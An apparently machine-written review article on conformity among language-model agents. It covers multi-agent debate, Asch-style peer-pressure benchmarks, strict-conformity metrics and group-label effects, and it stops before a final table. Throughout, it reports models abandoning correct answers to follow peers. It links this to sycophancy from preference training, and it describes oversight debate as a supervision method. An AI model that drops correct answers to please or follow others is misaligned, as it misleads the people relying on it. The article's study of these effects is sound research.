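# Conformity, dominance and role emergence in conversations among language model agents

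## Background: groups of people and groups of language model agents

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one piece at a time. ChatGPT and Claude are language models further trained to answer questions and follow instructions. Developers increasingly run several of these models together, in coding teams, research teams and panels that vote on an answer, so each model's output becomes part of the others' input. Social psychologists have studied how people in groups respond to one another for about a century, and researchers who work on groups of language models have borrowed much of their vocabulary and many of their experimental designs.

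An agent is one running instance of a language model that reads other agents' messages and replies. Several agents may share one model. For example, a developer can start three copies of the same system and give each its own conversation. The copies can still answer differently, because a model usually picks its words partly at random. An agent receives its peers' messages only as text in its context window, the stretch of text that the model takes in before it writes. Each message may have a label such as "Agent 2" above it. The agent doesn't receive facial expressions, tone of voice, or any message that the software leaves out. Peers are therefore very easy to fabricate. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) gave a model a question together with seven identical, wrong peer answers.

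### Group debate

In group debate, several agents answer a question, read one another's answers, revise their own, and usually vote. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes an early and influential version, which mostly used three copies of the ChatGPT of that time. Each copy first answered alone. The program then pasted the other two replies, including their reasoning, into each copy's context, along with the request "can you give an updated response". The experimenters could repeat this step for as many rounds as they wanted.

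In one of their multiple-choice examples, each face of a cube has a positive integer on it, and each corner is labeled with the product of the numbers on the three faces that meet there. The eight corner numbers add up to 1001. The task is to choose the sum of the six face numbers from (A) 18, (B) 13, (C) 1001 and (D) 31. Each corner uses one face from each of the three opposite pairs, so the sum of the eight products equals the product of the three pair sums. Since 1001 = 7 × 11 × 13, the pair sums are 7, 11 and 13, and the correct answer is D. Answering privately, agent 1 chose A, agent 2 chose C and agent 3 chose D, so a vote at that point would have been a three-way tie. Each agent then read the other two agents' replies, and all three answered D.

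Agents 1 and 2 both switched from a wrong answer to a peer's right one, which is beneficial adoption. If agent 3 had switched from its right answer to A, that would have been harmful adoption. Conformity means changing an answer to one that others gave, because they gave it. Most of the difficulty in this field comes from establishing that reason, since agents 1 and 2 would have given the same final answers whether they followed agent 3's algebra and found their own mistakes or just gave way.

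Du and colleagues reported clear gains from debate among agents. On arithmetic problems, a single agent was right 67.0% of the time, a vote among three agents that never saw each other's work 69.0%, and group debate 81.8%. On grade-school word problems, debate scored 85.0% and the vote 81.0%, with an uncertainty of nearly four points on each figure. In some cases, all the agents started out wrong and still reached the right answer, which a vote on their first answers could not have produced. The agents almost always converged on one answer, and the wording of the prompt affected how fast. Debates were longer when the prompt presented the peers' answers only "as additional advice" than when it told agents to update their answers "based off the opinion of other agents". Prompts that made agents more stubborn generally led to better final answers.

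Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) used much the same procedure in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*. Five copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered privately, took part in one exchange, and revised their answers once before a majority vote. In one condition the agents saw only which options their peers had chosen, and in another they also saw their peers' reasoning. The comparison is useful because an agent that sees only a peer's choice has no reasoning to check.

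### Oversight debate

A second procedure is also called debate. In an oversight debate, AI debaters argue opposite sides of a question before a human or AI judge, who decides which side is right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed it in *AI safety via debate* as a way for people to supervise AI systems whose work is too hard for them to check directly.

Each debater's only goal is to win, and the proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". In one example, the debaters answer the question of where to go on vacation. One proposes Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first then points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side has no answer that could change the judge's mind. The original rules let both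 debaters choose their own answers, but *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) describes a later form in which experimenters assign each debater an answer to defend. Results with judges are mixed. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, but weaker AI judges saw no similar benefit.

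Willingness to adopt the other side's view has different consequences in group debate, which seeks agreement, and oversight debate, in which opponents argue before a judge. An agent in a group debate that drops its answer for a better one has done what the procedure is meant to achieve. In the vacation example of oversight debate, Irving and colleagues say that a debater who switches from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through should lose, even if Hawaii is a good choice.

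### What the experiments borrow from social psychology

Solomon Asch, a psychologist at Swarthmore College, ran the best-known experiments on yielding to a group. *Studies of Independence and Conformity* (Asch, 1956) describes the procedure. A group of male students, usually seven to nine, sat in a classroom and matched a line on one card with one of three lines on another, calling out their choices in seat order. All but one were working for the experimenter. The real subject sat next to last, so he heard nearly everyone else answer before his turn. On 12 of the 18 comparisons, the others all named the same wrong line, which was off by 0.75 to 1.75 inches.

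Among 123 subjects, 36.8% of the answers on those 12 comparisons were wrong. In a control group of 37 students who wrote down their answers without hearing anyone else's, 0.7% were wrong. Asch noted that most of the subjects' answers were still correct and that people differed greatly. About a quarter never yielded, and about as many yielded on eight or more of the 12 comparisons.

Asch's variations on his experiment matter as much as the main result, since experimenters can easily repeat them with agents. *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) reported that subjects erred 3.6% of the time against one opponent, 13.6% against two and 31.8% against three. Larger majorities made little difference, and fifteen opponents produced no more errors than three. One ally who gave the correct answer cut errors to a quarter of their former level. Soffer and colleagues cite figures from Asch's first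 report, of 1951, that show an even steeper drop, from about 32% to 5.5%. Errors also fell, to 9%, when a dissenter chose a line that was even further off than the majority's. But if a truthful ally joined the majority halfway through, subjects yielded about as often as if they had never had an ally.

The basic effect has replicated well. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the line task at the University of Bern and found an error rate of 33%, or 25% when they paid subjects for correct answers. They also cite a meta-analysis by Bond and Smith that covers 44 strict replications, with an average error rate of 25%.

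In interviews, Asch's subjects gave very different reasons for yielding. Some had concluded that the others must be right, and some went along so as not to spoil the experimenter's results. In 1955 the social psychologists Deutsch and Gerard gave these two kinds of reason the names still used today, in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*. Informational influence is influence to accept what another person reports "as evidence about reality". Normative influence is influence to conform to other people's expectations. The two usually occur together, so it takes an experiment to separate them.

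Deutsch and Gerard used Asch's lines with three opponents and two series of trials, so that each subject faced a wrong majority 24 times. Subjects who sat face to face with the others made an average of 7.08 errors in the majority's direction. Subjects who pressed buttons behind partitions, believing that three unseen people were doing the same, made 5.92. Anonymity removed much of the reason to fit in, yet these subjects still erred far more often than people judging alone, and Deutsch and Gerard attributed the remaining errors to informational influence. They then told another set of anonymous subjects that the groups with the fewest errors would win theatre tickets. These subjects made more errors, 12.47 on average, apparently because the prize made them feel that they owed something to a team.

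In another of their conditions, which closely resembles group debate, anonymous subjects first wrote their own judgment on a sheet of paper, and errors fell from 5.92 to 1.37. Agents in a group debate also write down an answer before they see anyone else's. The agents of Du and colleagues still converged almost every time, although the human results might suggest that they would keep their first answers.

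Researchers first look for yielding in groups of agents, and their other questions follow from it. If agents speak in turn, early choices may sway later ones until private judgment no longer affects the outcome (a cascade). Discussion may also move a group further in the direction it already favoured, as it often does with people, which psychologists call group polarization. Some members may have more influence than others (dominance), and members may move towards a peer because of who that peer is or how it speaks (deference). Sociologists explain deference among people with theories of status. Members may also come to perform lastingly different functions (role differentiation), which the sociologist Robert Bales studied by sorting every remark in a discussion into fixed categories.

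### Why the human results do not simply carry over

When eight people each judge a line with their own eyes, their agreement is strong evidence, which is part of what made the position of Asch's subject so uncomfortable. Agents in a uniform group, one built on copies of a single model, share the same training and tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence. Hao and colleagues explain that their agents answered "independently" only in the sense that they did not communicate, and that the answers are not statistically independent.

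In Hao and colleagues' experiment, one copy of GPT-4o answered 75.13% of 4,900 exam questions correctly. If five agents of that accuracy made unrelated errors, a majority of them would be right about 90% of the time, but the actual vote of five copies was right only 76.22% of the time. The copies disagreed on only 1,048 questions, and the reported accuracies imply that all five gave the same wrong answer on roughly 550 of the others. On those questions, no agent could have learned the right answer from a peer. Some of this agreement comes from running the model at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from its choice of words. A group of agents built on different models should share fewer errors. Still, agreement among five copies is much weaker evidence than agreement among five people, and an agent that treats the copies as five independent sources is making a mistake that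 Asch's subjects were not making.

The other obstacle is training. In 2023, Du and colleagues found their agents "agreeable" and suspected that the cause was how developers turn a raw language model into an assistant. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's responses and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) notes that those preferences can favour sycophantic responses, which tell people what they want to hear. An agent may therefore give way out of a habit learned in training, with no group to belong to and no ridicule to fear, and neither of Deutsch and Gerard's two categories quite fits that case.

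Soffer and colleagues found a possible effect of this training in 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. When the peers had no labels, the models adopted the majority's wrong answer in 13.3% of trials. When the experimenters placed the model in a "blue" group and the majority in a "green" one, the rate fell to 4.2%. When they told the model that it was an AI and that the majority were humans, the rate was 11.8%, close to the rate without labels. Training that rewards deference to people would explain why human outsiders kept their influence. Soffer and colleagues also raise another possible explanation, that the models may have assumed the unlabelled participants were human.

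The same experiments tested Asch's single-ally variation. When the models had to answer at once, they conformed to a wrong majority from their own group in 16.7% of trials. The rate was almost unchanged, at 16.4%, with one correct ally from that group, and rose to 21.4% with a correct ally from the other group. When Soffer and colleagues let the models reason in writing first, conformity to an unlabelled majority fell by half, to 6.7%, and an ally from the model's own group reduced conformity to a wrong majority from the other group.

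## How often agents give up an answer because others disagree

The simplest measure of yielding is the share of answers that agents change after seeing their peers' answers. Hao and colleagues had five GPT-4o agents reconsider questions on which they had disagreed. The agents changed 46.85% of their answers when they saw one another's answers and 36.98% when they did not. A model's answer to a hard question is often unstable, so if researchers only compare answers before and after agents see their peers' answers, they count this instability as social influence.

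### The first benchmarks

In *Conformity in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) adapted Asch's design to four families of small open-weight models (Llama 3, Mistral, Qwen2 and Gemma 2). Each model read a transcript in which up to nine participants all chose the same wrong answer, then gave its own. For factual questions, Zhu and colleagues used only those the model had answered correctly alone, and counted how often it switched to the participants' answer. The rate generally rose with the number of participants. It was also higher on harder subjects and on questions where the model had been less confident in its first answer.

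As a control, the participants in some transcripts gave randomly chosen answers, so there was no majority to follow. Llama 3's accuracy then hardly fell as the number of participants grew, which suggests that it fell in the other transcripts because the participants agreed, not because the transcripts were long. The experiment drops every factual question that the model got wrong alone, so it can detect when the model gives up a correct answer for a wrong one, but not when the other participants correct its mistake. The experiments of Soffer and colleagues have the same limit.

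In *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, Weng, Chen and Wang (2025) tested 11 models, the newest from 2024, on BenchForm, their benchmark of 3,299 multiple-choice questions, mostly reasoning problems. Six scripted peers all gave the wrong answer in one condition and the right answer in another. To measure harm, the researchers took the questions that a model had answered correctly alone and calculated the share it got wrong after reading the peers' wrong answers. This share was 24.4% for GPT-4o and 10.0% for Llama-3.1-405B.

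In two more conditions, the peers had a track record. When the peers had been right in earlier discussions and then agreed on a wrong answer, GPT-4o lost 37.9% of its right answers. When they had been wrong earlier and then all gave the correct answer, Llama-3.1-8B got 91.2% of the questions wrong that it had answered correctly alone. Weng and colleagues call this a conformity rate too, but a model that drops a right answer when six peers endorse it is moving away from the group. Their formula counts any loss of a right answer, whatever answer the peers gave, and they didn't ask the models again without peers to see how many answers would have changed anyway.

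A related problem is that a model guessing among four options will sometimes be right, and the experimenter then records a correct answer that the model has no basis for keeping. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) examined this in 23 open-weight models released between 2023 and 2026. Four scripted peers who agreed on a wrong answer overturned 22.8% of the models' correct answers on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and 54.8% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. The paper estimates that guesses made up about 12% of the correct answers on MMLU and up to 57% on GPQA.

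When Hussain and Nielbo counted only answers that the model had also kept against a single wrong peer, the rates fell to 14.7% and 34.4%. This filter probably excludes some real conformity as well as guesses, since a model that changes its answer after one peer disagrees may well have known the right one. On MMLU, 83.6% of the abandoned answers were replaced by the option the peers had named, whereas random changes would have been spread across the three wrong options.

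### Asking again without peers

Hao and colleagues compared each agent's responses across three calls. They gave five GPT-4o agents 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, and used the 1,048 on which the agents disagreed. Records are missing for eight of these, which leaves 1,040 questions and 5,200 agent-question pairs. Every call included the agent's original answer and ended with the same request to reconsider the question. One call also showed the agent its peers' answers, another showed their answers and reasoning, and the third showed nothing from its peers.

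The answer changed in 1,923 pairs without peers and in 2,436 pairs when the agents saw their peers' answers. Using the difference of 513 pairs, about 10% of the total, to measure the peers' effect hides how many answers changed in only one condition. The answer changed both times in 1,342 pairs, only when the agent saw its peers' answers in 1,094, and only when it didn't in 581. The subtraction cancels the 581 against more than half of the 1,094.

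Hao and colleagues therefore define strict conformity pair by pair. Write *a₀* for an agent's first answer, *a₁* for its answer after reconsidering alone, and *a₂* for its answer after seeing its peers' answers. A pair counts as strict conformity if *a₁* = *a₀*, *a₂* ≠ *a₀*, and *a₂* is an answer that at least one peer had given. The strict conformity rate divides the number of such pairs by the number in which the agent kept its answer when it reconsidered alone:

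960 / (5,200 − 1,923) = 960 / 3,277 = 29.3%

The remaining 134 of the 1,094 pairs moved to an answer that no peer had given.

This rate is not far below the error rate of Asch's subjects, but the comparison means little because yielding always made those subjects wrong. By contrast, of the 960 switches by GPT-4o agents, 349 went from wrong to right, 295 from right to wrong, and 316 from one wrong answer to another. The agents' rate also covers only disputed questions.

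In another 487 pairs, the agent kept its answer when working alone and when shown only its peers' answers, but switched to a peer's answer after reading the reasoning. Slightly more of these switches were harmful (166) than beneficial (146), and the other 175 again replaced one wrong answer with another.

A single call is weak evidence that an answer is stable. Hao and colleagues asked GPT-4o each of the 198 questions in GPQA-Diamond, a subset of GPQA, three times in identical words, and 22.4% of the pairs of replies to the same question differed. So an agent that kept its answer once might have changed it on another try, and some of the 960 switches may have matched a peer's answer by chance. The control could also undercount conformity, because it excludes all 1,923 unstable pairs, and some of those agents may have followed their peers too. GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when the experimenters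 asked it to answer again and 16.7% when they asked it to reconsider, so part of the 37% is probably a response to the word "reconsider", which may hint at a mistake.

In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) asked each question many times to account for instability in the models' answers. They tested six recent models: GPT-6 Sol and Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, and Gemini 3.8 Flash and 4 Argon. Each model first filled gaps in sentences in its own words, 100 times per gap. For the "______ destruction of the rainforest", for example, GPT-6 Luna most often wrote "relentless". Each model then chose between candidate words, 100 times alone and 100 times after reading that a number of invented participants had all picked the word it favoured less. Conformity is measured as the difference in how often the model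 chose that word, which cancels out the ordinary variation present in both conditions.

All six models conformed. With ten participants, the models' choices shifted by an average of 49 percentage points towards a word that the model had sometimes written itself, ranging from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The average shift was 30 points towards a word that the model had never written but that meant nearly the same as its favourite, and zero towards a word with a very different meaning. The test is narrow. It used ten sentences with no single right answer, so switching from one suitable word to another was not a mistake. Still, the models behaved quite differently from Asch's subjects, many of whom agreed with the group when it chose a line that was plainly the wrong length.

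### How many peers have to be right

In Hao and colleagues' experiment, some agents gave a wrong answer and kept it when they reconsidered alone. Of these agents, 49.2% had no peer with the right answer, and only 11.3% faced a majority that was right.

To test how the number of correct peers affects an agent's accuracy, Hao and colleagues took 250 questions on which a GPT-4o agent had been wrong in this stable way, and made up the answers of its four peers. When three peers gave one wrong answer and the fourth gave a different wrong answer, accuracy was 5.6%. Changing only the fourth peer's answer to the right one raised accuracy to 14.0%. Accuracy reached 61.2% with two correct peers and 89.2% with three.

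The biggest jump came when a second peer gave the correct answer and the wrong answer lost its majority. If GPT-4o had been able to recognise the right answer when it saw it, one correct peer would have been enough, so it seems to have relied mostly on how many peers gave each answer. But the agents saw no reasoning in this test, so they had little else to base a choice on.

### What happens to the vote

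Reading one another's answers and reasoning improved the accuracy of the GPT-4o agents' vote no more than reconsidering alone did. Over all 4,900 questions, accuracy rose from 76.22% on their first answers to 77.35% in both cases. The full exchange used 57% more tokens than reconsidering alone (7,019 per question against 4,469). Tokens are the pieces of text by which developers measure and pay for a model's work.

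On the disputed questions, individual agents were right 45.87% of the time after the full exchange, compared with 42.17% after reconsidering alone. But correcting an agent changes the group's vote only if it tips the majority. Compared with reconsidering alone, the exchange turned 107 wrong majority votes into right ones and 107 right ones into wrong ones, so the vote was no more accurate overall.

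The much larger gains that Du and colleagues reported in 2023 came from comparing debate with a vote on first answers. In Hao and colleagues' data, the same comparison shows a gain of about one percentage point, and the agents achieved all of it on a second attempt without talking to each other. A fair test of debate therefore has to give the agents without peers a second attempt too. The later result doesn't show that the earlier gains were illusory, because the two experiments used different models and tasks.

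Debate can also make the vote worse. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, ran live debates among three agents in ten different line-ups of GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. On common-sense questions, the vote after two rounds of debate was less accurate than the vote on first answers in all ten line-ups, and on MMLU it was less accurate in seven. The largest drop, from 40.0% to 28.0%, occurred in a group of one Llama and two Mistral agents, the weaker models in the experiment. Groups of three GPT-4o-mini agents barely changed. On grade-school mathematics, six of the ten line-ups improved. Each figure comes from repeated samples of 100 questions, so many of the differences are small relative to the sampling error, but the losses in the weakest groups are too large to dismiss as sampling error.

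### Differences between models

The rate varies by model. Hao and colleagues repeated their experiment with groups of five DeepSeek-V4-Flash agents and groups of five Qwen3-Plus agents. The DeepSeek agents disagreed on only 141 of the 4,900 questions. When they reconsidered those questions alone, they changed 11.91% of their answers, compared with 74.07% for the Qwen agents. The reported counts imply strict conformity rates of about 22% for DeepSeek, 29% for GPT-4o and 39% for Qwen.

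Qwen's results also show how badly the simple measure can fail. Its agents changed 47.83% of their answers after seeing their peers' answers, far fewer than when they reconsidered alone. Subtracting the rate alone from the rate with peers would therefore give Qwen a negative susceptibility to peers. Yet when an agent's answer was stable without peers, which was rare, the agent switched to a peer's answer more than a third of the time. Hao and colleagues suggest that seeing peers' answers may have made an otherwise erratic model more stable, even while it led some agents to adopt those answers.

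Hussain and Nielbo found an even wider range among their 23 models. When its peers unanimously gave a wrong answer, Yi-1.5-34B-Chat gave up 1.8% of its correct MMLU answers, while DeepSeek-V2-Lite-Chat gave up 83.7%. Models that were more accurate on MMLU tended to yield less (a correlation of −0.64). The number of parameters a model uses for each word made no difference, at least among these models, which have 14 to 70 billion parameters in total. Resistance to peers on one kind of question also did not carry over to another. Yi gave up 63.0% of its correct answers on SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts without offering any options.

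The choice of questions can matter more than the choice of model. In another of Hao and colleagues' tests, each model faced three peers with a wrong answer and one with the right answer, on questions that both GPT-4o and Qwen3-Plus had answered correctly alone. These included many easy questions, on which copies of the model would never have disagreed. GPT-4o abandoned 5.05% of its answers, and Qwen3-Plus abandoned 2.91%. The 29.3% figure for GPT-4o comes from questions on which copies of the model did disagree, so it is not a general rate of giving in to peers.

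### Is it easier to mislead an agent than to correct it?

Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, found that agreement among peers did more to mislead models than to correct them. They gave 2,500 multiple-choice questions to four open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters (Qwen2.5, Mistral, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1). Each model answered alone, read short invented messages from six peers, and answered again. When three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one, the models abandoned 15.6% of their right answers and corrected 32.7% of their wrong ones. They abandoned 62.9% of their right answers when all six peers named the same wrong answer, and corrected 51.5% of their wrong ones when all six were right. Unanimity therefore increased the loss of right answers by 47.3 percentage points, but the correction of wrong ones by only 18.8.

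Hao and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion for GPT-4o, but it depends on which agents they count. Among agents with stable answers, 295 of the 1,466 that were right at first (20.1%) adopted a wrong answer from a peer, and 349 of the 1,811 that were wrong at first (19.3%) adopted the right one. On these figures, agents are about as easy to mislead as to correct. However, 891 of the 1,811 had no peer with the right answer and so could not have adopted it. Of the 920 that had such a peer, 37.9% adopted the right answer.

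That comparison is still uneven, because agents that were right usually had more peers who agreed with them. The table sorts the agents by how many of their four peers shared their first answer. All of the agents saw their peers' answers but not their reasons.

| Peers sharing the agent's answer | Right agents that adopted a wrong answer | Wrong agents that adopted the right answer, if a peer had it |
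|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.4% | 60.1% |
| 1 | 41.6% | 47.9% |
| 2 | 22.4% | 34.0% |
| 3 | 6.3% | 18.9% |

Hao and colleagues then calculated the two overall rates as if right and wrong agents had the same mix of support. Harmful adoption was 24.4% and beneficial adoption was 33.1%. When the agents also saw their peers' reasons, the rates were 32.1% and 40.4%.

The last row gives the cleanest comparison because its two situations mirror each other. In both, four agents agree, one dissents, and a member of the majority either switches to the dissenter's answer or stays. GPT-4o agents switched three times as often when the dissenter was right as when the dissenter was wrong. The first row shows the reverse, with agents that stood alone more easily misled than corrected. When the agents also saw reasons, the gap was larger, with 95.9% misled against 75.8% corrected. However, the first row includes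 only 98 agents that were right and alone, and its two situations don't mirror each other exactly. A right agent without support faces four wrong peers, whereas a wrong agent without support may face one peer who is right and three who are wrong in other ways. But Qu and colleagues also tested a model without support, by giving it six unanimous peers, and the results of the two experiments agree.

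Much of the remaining conflict comes from Qu and colleagues' baseline, a mixed condition in which the right answer already leads with three votes. That lead helps models that were right at first keep their answers and helps those that were wrong correct theirs. Moving from this baseline to six wrong peers is therefore a much larger change than moving to six right peers. Comparing the two unanimous conditions directly shrinks the gap to 62.9% versus 51.5%.

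Unstable answers explain some of the remaining gap between how often peers mislead a model and how often they correct it. Qu and colleagues count a right answer as lost if any wrong option replaces it, but count a wrong answer as corrected only if the right option replaces it. A model that changes answers at random will therefore look easy to mislead and hard to correct. Two of their four models, Mistral and Llama, were unstable in this way and changed about 44% of their answers even when all six peers said they were unsure. Qwen2.5 was much steadier, and unanimous peers corrected it slightly more often than they misled it (98.2% against 95.5%). Gemma 2 doesn't fit this explanation, because it was also steady but unanimous peers overturned 18.4% of its right answers and corrected only 5.0% of its wrong ones.

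Qu and colleagues offer two further explanations. Their peers gave no reasons, and a bare answer may raise doubt without helping a model solve the problem. The questions a model first gets wrong are also likely to be harder. But both points apply equally to Weng and colleagues' experiments, which also used six scripted peers and had a different result. In six of the seven models for which they report both rates, the share of wrong answers that unanimous right peers corrected was larger than the share of right answers that unanimous wrong peers overturned. For Qwen2-72B, the shares were 56.1% and 28.9%. Across Hussain and Nielbo's 23 models, right peers corrected 59.1% of the wrong answers on MMLU, while wrong peers overturned 22.8% of the right ones. Right peers also corrected a larger share than wrong peers overturned on GPQA and SimpleQA.

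Simulated peers therefore can't fully explain Qu and colleagues' result. The experiments suggest that most models give up a wrong answer more readily than a right one under equal pressure, and that some small models are an exception. In a real group the pressure is seldom equal. An agent that is wrong often has no peer who could correct it, so a tendency to adopt right answers more readily than wrong ones can still leave the group's vote unchanged.

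### Telling agents to stand firm

To reduce harmful conformity, Hao and colleagues trained a simple statistical model to predict which GPT-4o agents would adopt a peer's answer. They told the 20% most likely to do so to change their answer only if they could name a concrete fault in it. Among those agents, harmful adoption fell by 1.4 percentage points and beneficial adoption by 2.1, with no detectable change in accuracy. The researchers could predict fairly well which agents would switch, but much less well which switches would do harm.

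Hussain and Nielbo found the same trade-off with five different methods. With the most effective one, an instruction to reconsider the question on its own merits, models kept 7.9 percentage points more of their right answers on MMLU but accepted 15.3 points fewer corrections. The one exception was step-by-step reasoning before answering, which helped only in subjects such as mathematics and physics, where a model can derive the answer. In those subjects, models kept 7.2 points more of their right answers and also accepted 9.6 points more corrections. Neither rate changed appreciably in subjects that depend on recall. Qu and colleagues' smaller models gained less from step-by-step reasoning. It reduced the damage done by unanimous wrong peers from 63.9% to 36.5%, but it also made the models less likely to accept a correction, apparently because they kept relying on the faulty reasoning behind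 their first answer.

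## Why an agent gives way

### Hard questions

Agents yield most on the questions they find hardest. Soffer and colleagues found that a model tended to conform more on tasks where the other 11 models did worse (an average rank correlation of 0.48 across nine tasks). Hussain and Nielbo found a much stronger correlation across the 57 subjects of MMLU, where conformity rose as accuracy fell (−0.92). On SimpleQA, models abandoned 71.0% of their correct answers when all their peers gave the same wrong one. They did so more often when the answer was a number (77.5%) or a date (74.4%) than when it was a person's name (59.8%). Hussain and Nielbo conclude that models yield where they can't check an answer. Lucky guesses probably explain part of the pattern.

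Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia (2026), in *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents*, tested 12 open-weight models on pictures. In the simplest task, the model sees three coloured squares, a reference and two candidates, and picks the candidate that matches the reference. The task is harder when the candidates' colours are closer. To exclude guesses, they kept only images that the model, working alone, was practically certain to get right. They then told the model that other participants had chosen the wrong square. In Qwen2.5 32B, conformity still rose with difficulty (a rank correlation of 0.97).

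Bellina and colleagues found that a model's confidence had no consistent effect on whether it yielded, although Zhu and colleagues had found that less confident models yielded more. Bellina and colleagues measured confidence by the model's raw score for the right option. The model's choice depends on how far that score exceeds the score for the wrong option, so their result is weak evidence that confidence doesn't matter.

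### The number of peers, and whether they agree

Social impact theory, which the psychologist Bibb Latané set out in 1981, holds that a group's influence on a person depends on how many people are in it, how much authority or expertise they have, and how close they are to the person in space, time or relationship. Bellina and colleagues varied all three. In most models, wrong answers became steadily more likely as the number of participants grew to ten, and some models followed the group almost every time. In a few of the larger models, conformity levelled off after three or four participants, as it did among Asch's subjects. Authoritative labels, a shared nationality and an arbitrary shared group each raised conformity. It fell when the prompt said that the participants were far away or had answered long ago.

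These results agree with the theory, but almost any rise would have supported it, because Bellina and colleagues write it only as an unspecified function of the three quantities. The effect did level off in the recent models that Rajasekaran and Vasileiou tested. The models' choices shifted by an average of 22 percentage points with one invented participant and 49 with ten, but the shift grew by less than 3 points between five and ten.

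Results are mixed on whether one correct ally reduces an agent's conformity, as it did for Asch's subjects. In Qwen2.5 32B, conformity dropped sharply when a fifth of the answers in the prompt were right, and almost disappeared when half were. In Hussain and Nielbo's experiment, one correct peer in an otherwise wrong group lowered conformity on MMLU from 22.8% to 15.3%. Yet Soffer and colleagues found no average benefit from one unlabelled ally among seven peers (14.1% with the ally, 13.3% without).

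Model size explains some of the disagreement. In the four largest models Soffer and colleagues tested, with at least 27 billion parameters, the conformity rate fell with each added ally, from 7.1% with none to 1.3% with three. The models with 7 to 14 billion parameters conformed slightly more with one ally than with none. Their rate fell clearly only when the allies neared a majority, so most of these smaller models seem to respond to how many agents give each answer.

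What the dissenter says also matters. When Hussain and Nielbo used a dissenter who gave a different wrong answer, the models kept only 1.5 percentage points more of their right answers on MMLU, a change too small to distinguish from chance. An argument can help much more than a bare answer. In *Not Just RLHF*, Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B questions it could answer confidently, along with three other models' arguments for a wrong answer. The model gave up 75.75% of its right answers. A single dissenter who argued for the right answer cut that rate by 54 to 73 percentage points, depending on how the prompt presented the messages.

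Llama 3.1 8B also gave way much more often when it was told that its peers agreed. It gave up 35.75% of its right answers when the three arguments appeared without names, and 81.00% when the experimenters added a closing sentence saying that all three agreed. That sentence added no information, since the three arguments already supported the same option.

### Named and secret ballots

All these questions have a right answer, so a model may follow its peers because it treats their answers as evidence. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) used a question with no right answer, whether a group should display a banana or an apple in a room.

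The experimenters gave the model a prompt that describes it as one of 20 people at a meeting. In this scenario, the model privately prefers, say, the apple, and the people it has asked all prefer the banana. The model then votes. In one version everyone can see who voted for what, and in the other the ballot is secret. The peers' opinions are the same in both, so any difference in the votes comes from the sentence about visibility. The experimenters also swapped the fruits, in case a model was biased toward one of them.

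GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 70B followed their four peers more often in the named ballot. Naming the ballot barely affected GPT-5.1, but it conformed much more when the prompt added that the vote would count in its performance review, and more when the prompt said it would keep working with the same people. None of these conditions changed how often Llama 3.1 8B conformed.

To compare this with informational influence, Bito and colleagues told the models that the peers had seen the room and noted its wall colour and lighting. Five of the six models then followed the peers more often, with Llama 3.1 8B again the exception. In another test, four of the six were more likely to follow a speaker if a record of past meetings showed others agreeing with that speaker.

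The experiment depends on a handful of sentences. The researchers ran each prompt 120 times, but most of the models were at or near temperature 0, so the repetitions add much less evidence than 120 different prompts would. Bellina and colleagues addressed this problem in their colour task by writing 100 differently worded pairs of sentences that told the model whether other participants would see its answer. Most of the 12 models conformed more when told that others would see it. The effect of visibility therefore doesn't depend on one particular wording, and it also occurs when there is a right answer.

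Bito and colleagues also looked for the two kinds of influence inside Llama 3.1 70B. They recorded the model's internal state just before it voted and subtracted the state for the secret ballot from the state for the named one. They did the same for informed and uninformed peers. In roughly the first 25 layers, the two differences pointed in different directions, and they suggest that the two kinds of conformity may have distinct mechanisms. But one pair of prompts differs in its description of the ballot, and the other in its description of walls and lighting. The model's early layers would probably represent those descriptions differently even if neither affected the vote.

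### Group labels

Soffer and colleagues studied whether a model's tendency to conform depends on who its peers are. They tested 12 open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The nine tasks included science questions, logic puzzles and a text version of Asch's line-comparison test, with the lines drawn as rows of equals signs. A model first answered each question alone. If it was right, it saw the question again in a new conversation, after the answers of seven invented participants who all chose the same wrong option and gave no reasons.

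The experimenters told the model its group in one sentence and labelled each participant with theirs. They tried three divisions: arbitrary blue and green groups, AIs and humans, and the model's own family and GPT models. On average across the three, the models adopted the wrong answer in 16.7% of trials when the majority came from their own group and 7.6% when it came from the other group. Without labels, the rate was 13.3%.

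Soffer and colleagues cite a 1990 experiment by the social psychologist Dominic Abrams and colleagues. People's conformity was 58% with a majority from their own group, 8% with a majority from another group and 32% without groups. (Soffer and colleagues give the same 32% for Asch's subjects, so it may not be a baseline from the 1990 experiment.) The models' conformity shifts in the same directions, but much less, and sharing a group with the majority affects them less than being in a different one. The evidence for the effect of a shared group is also weaker. The effect was clear for colours and for AIs, but for model families it was clear only when the researchers left out Llama 3.2 3B, which conformed unusually often without labels.

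The table shows what happened when one of the seven participants gave the right answer. All figures are averages over the three divisions.

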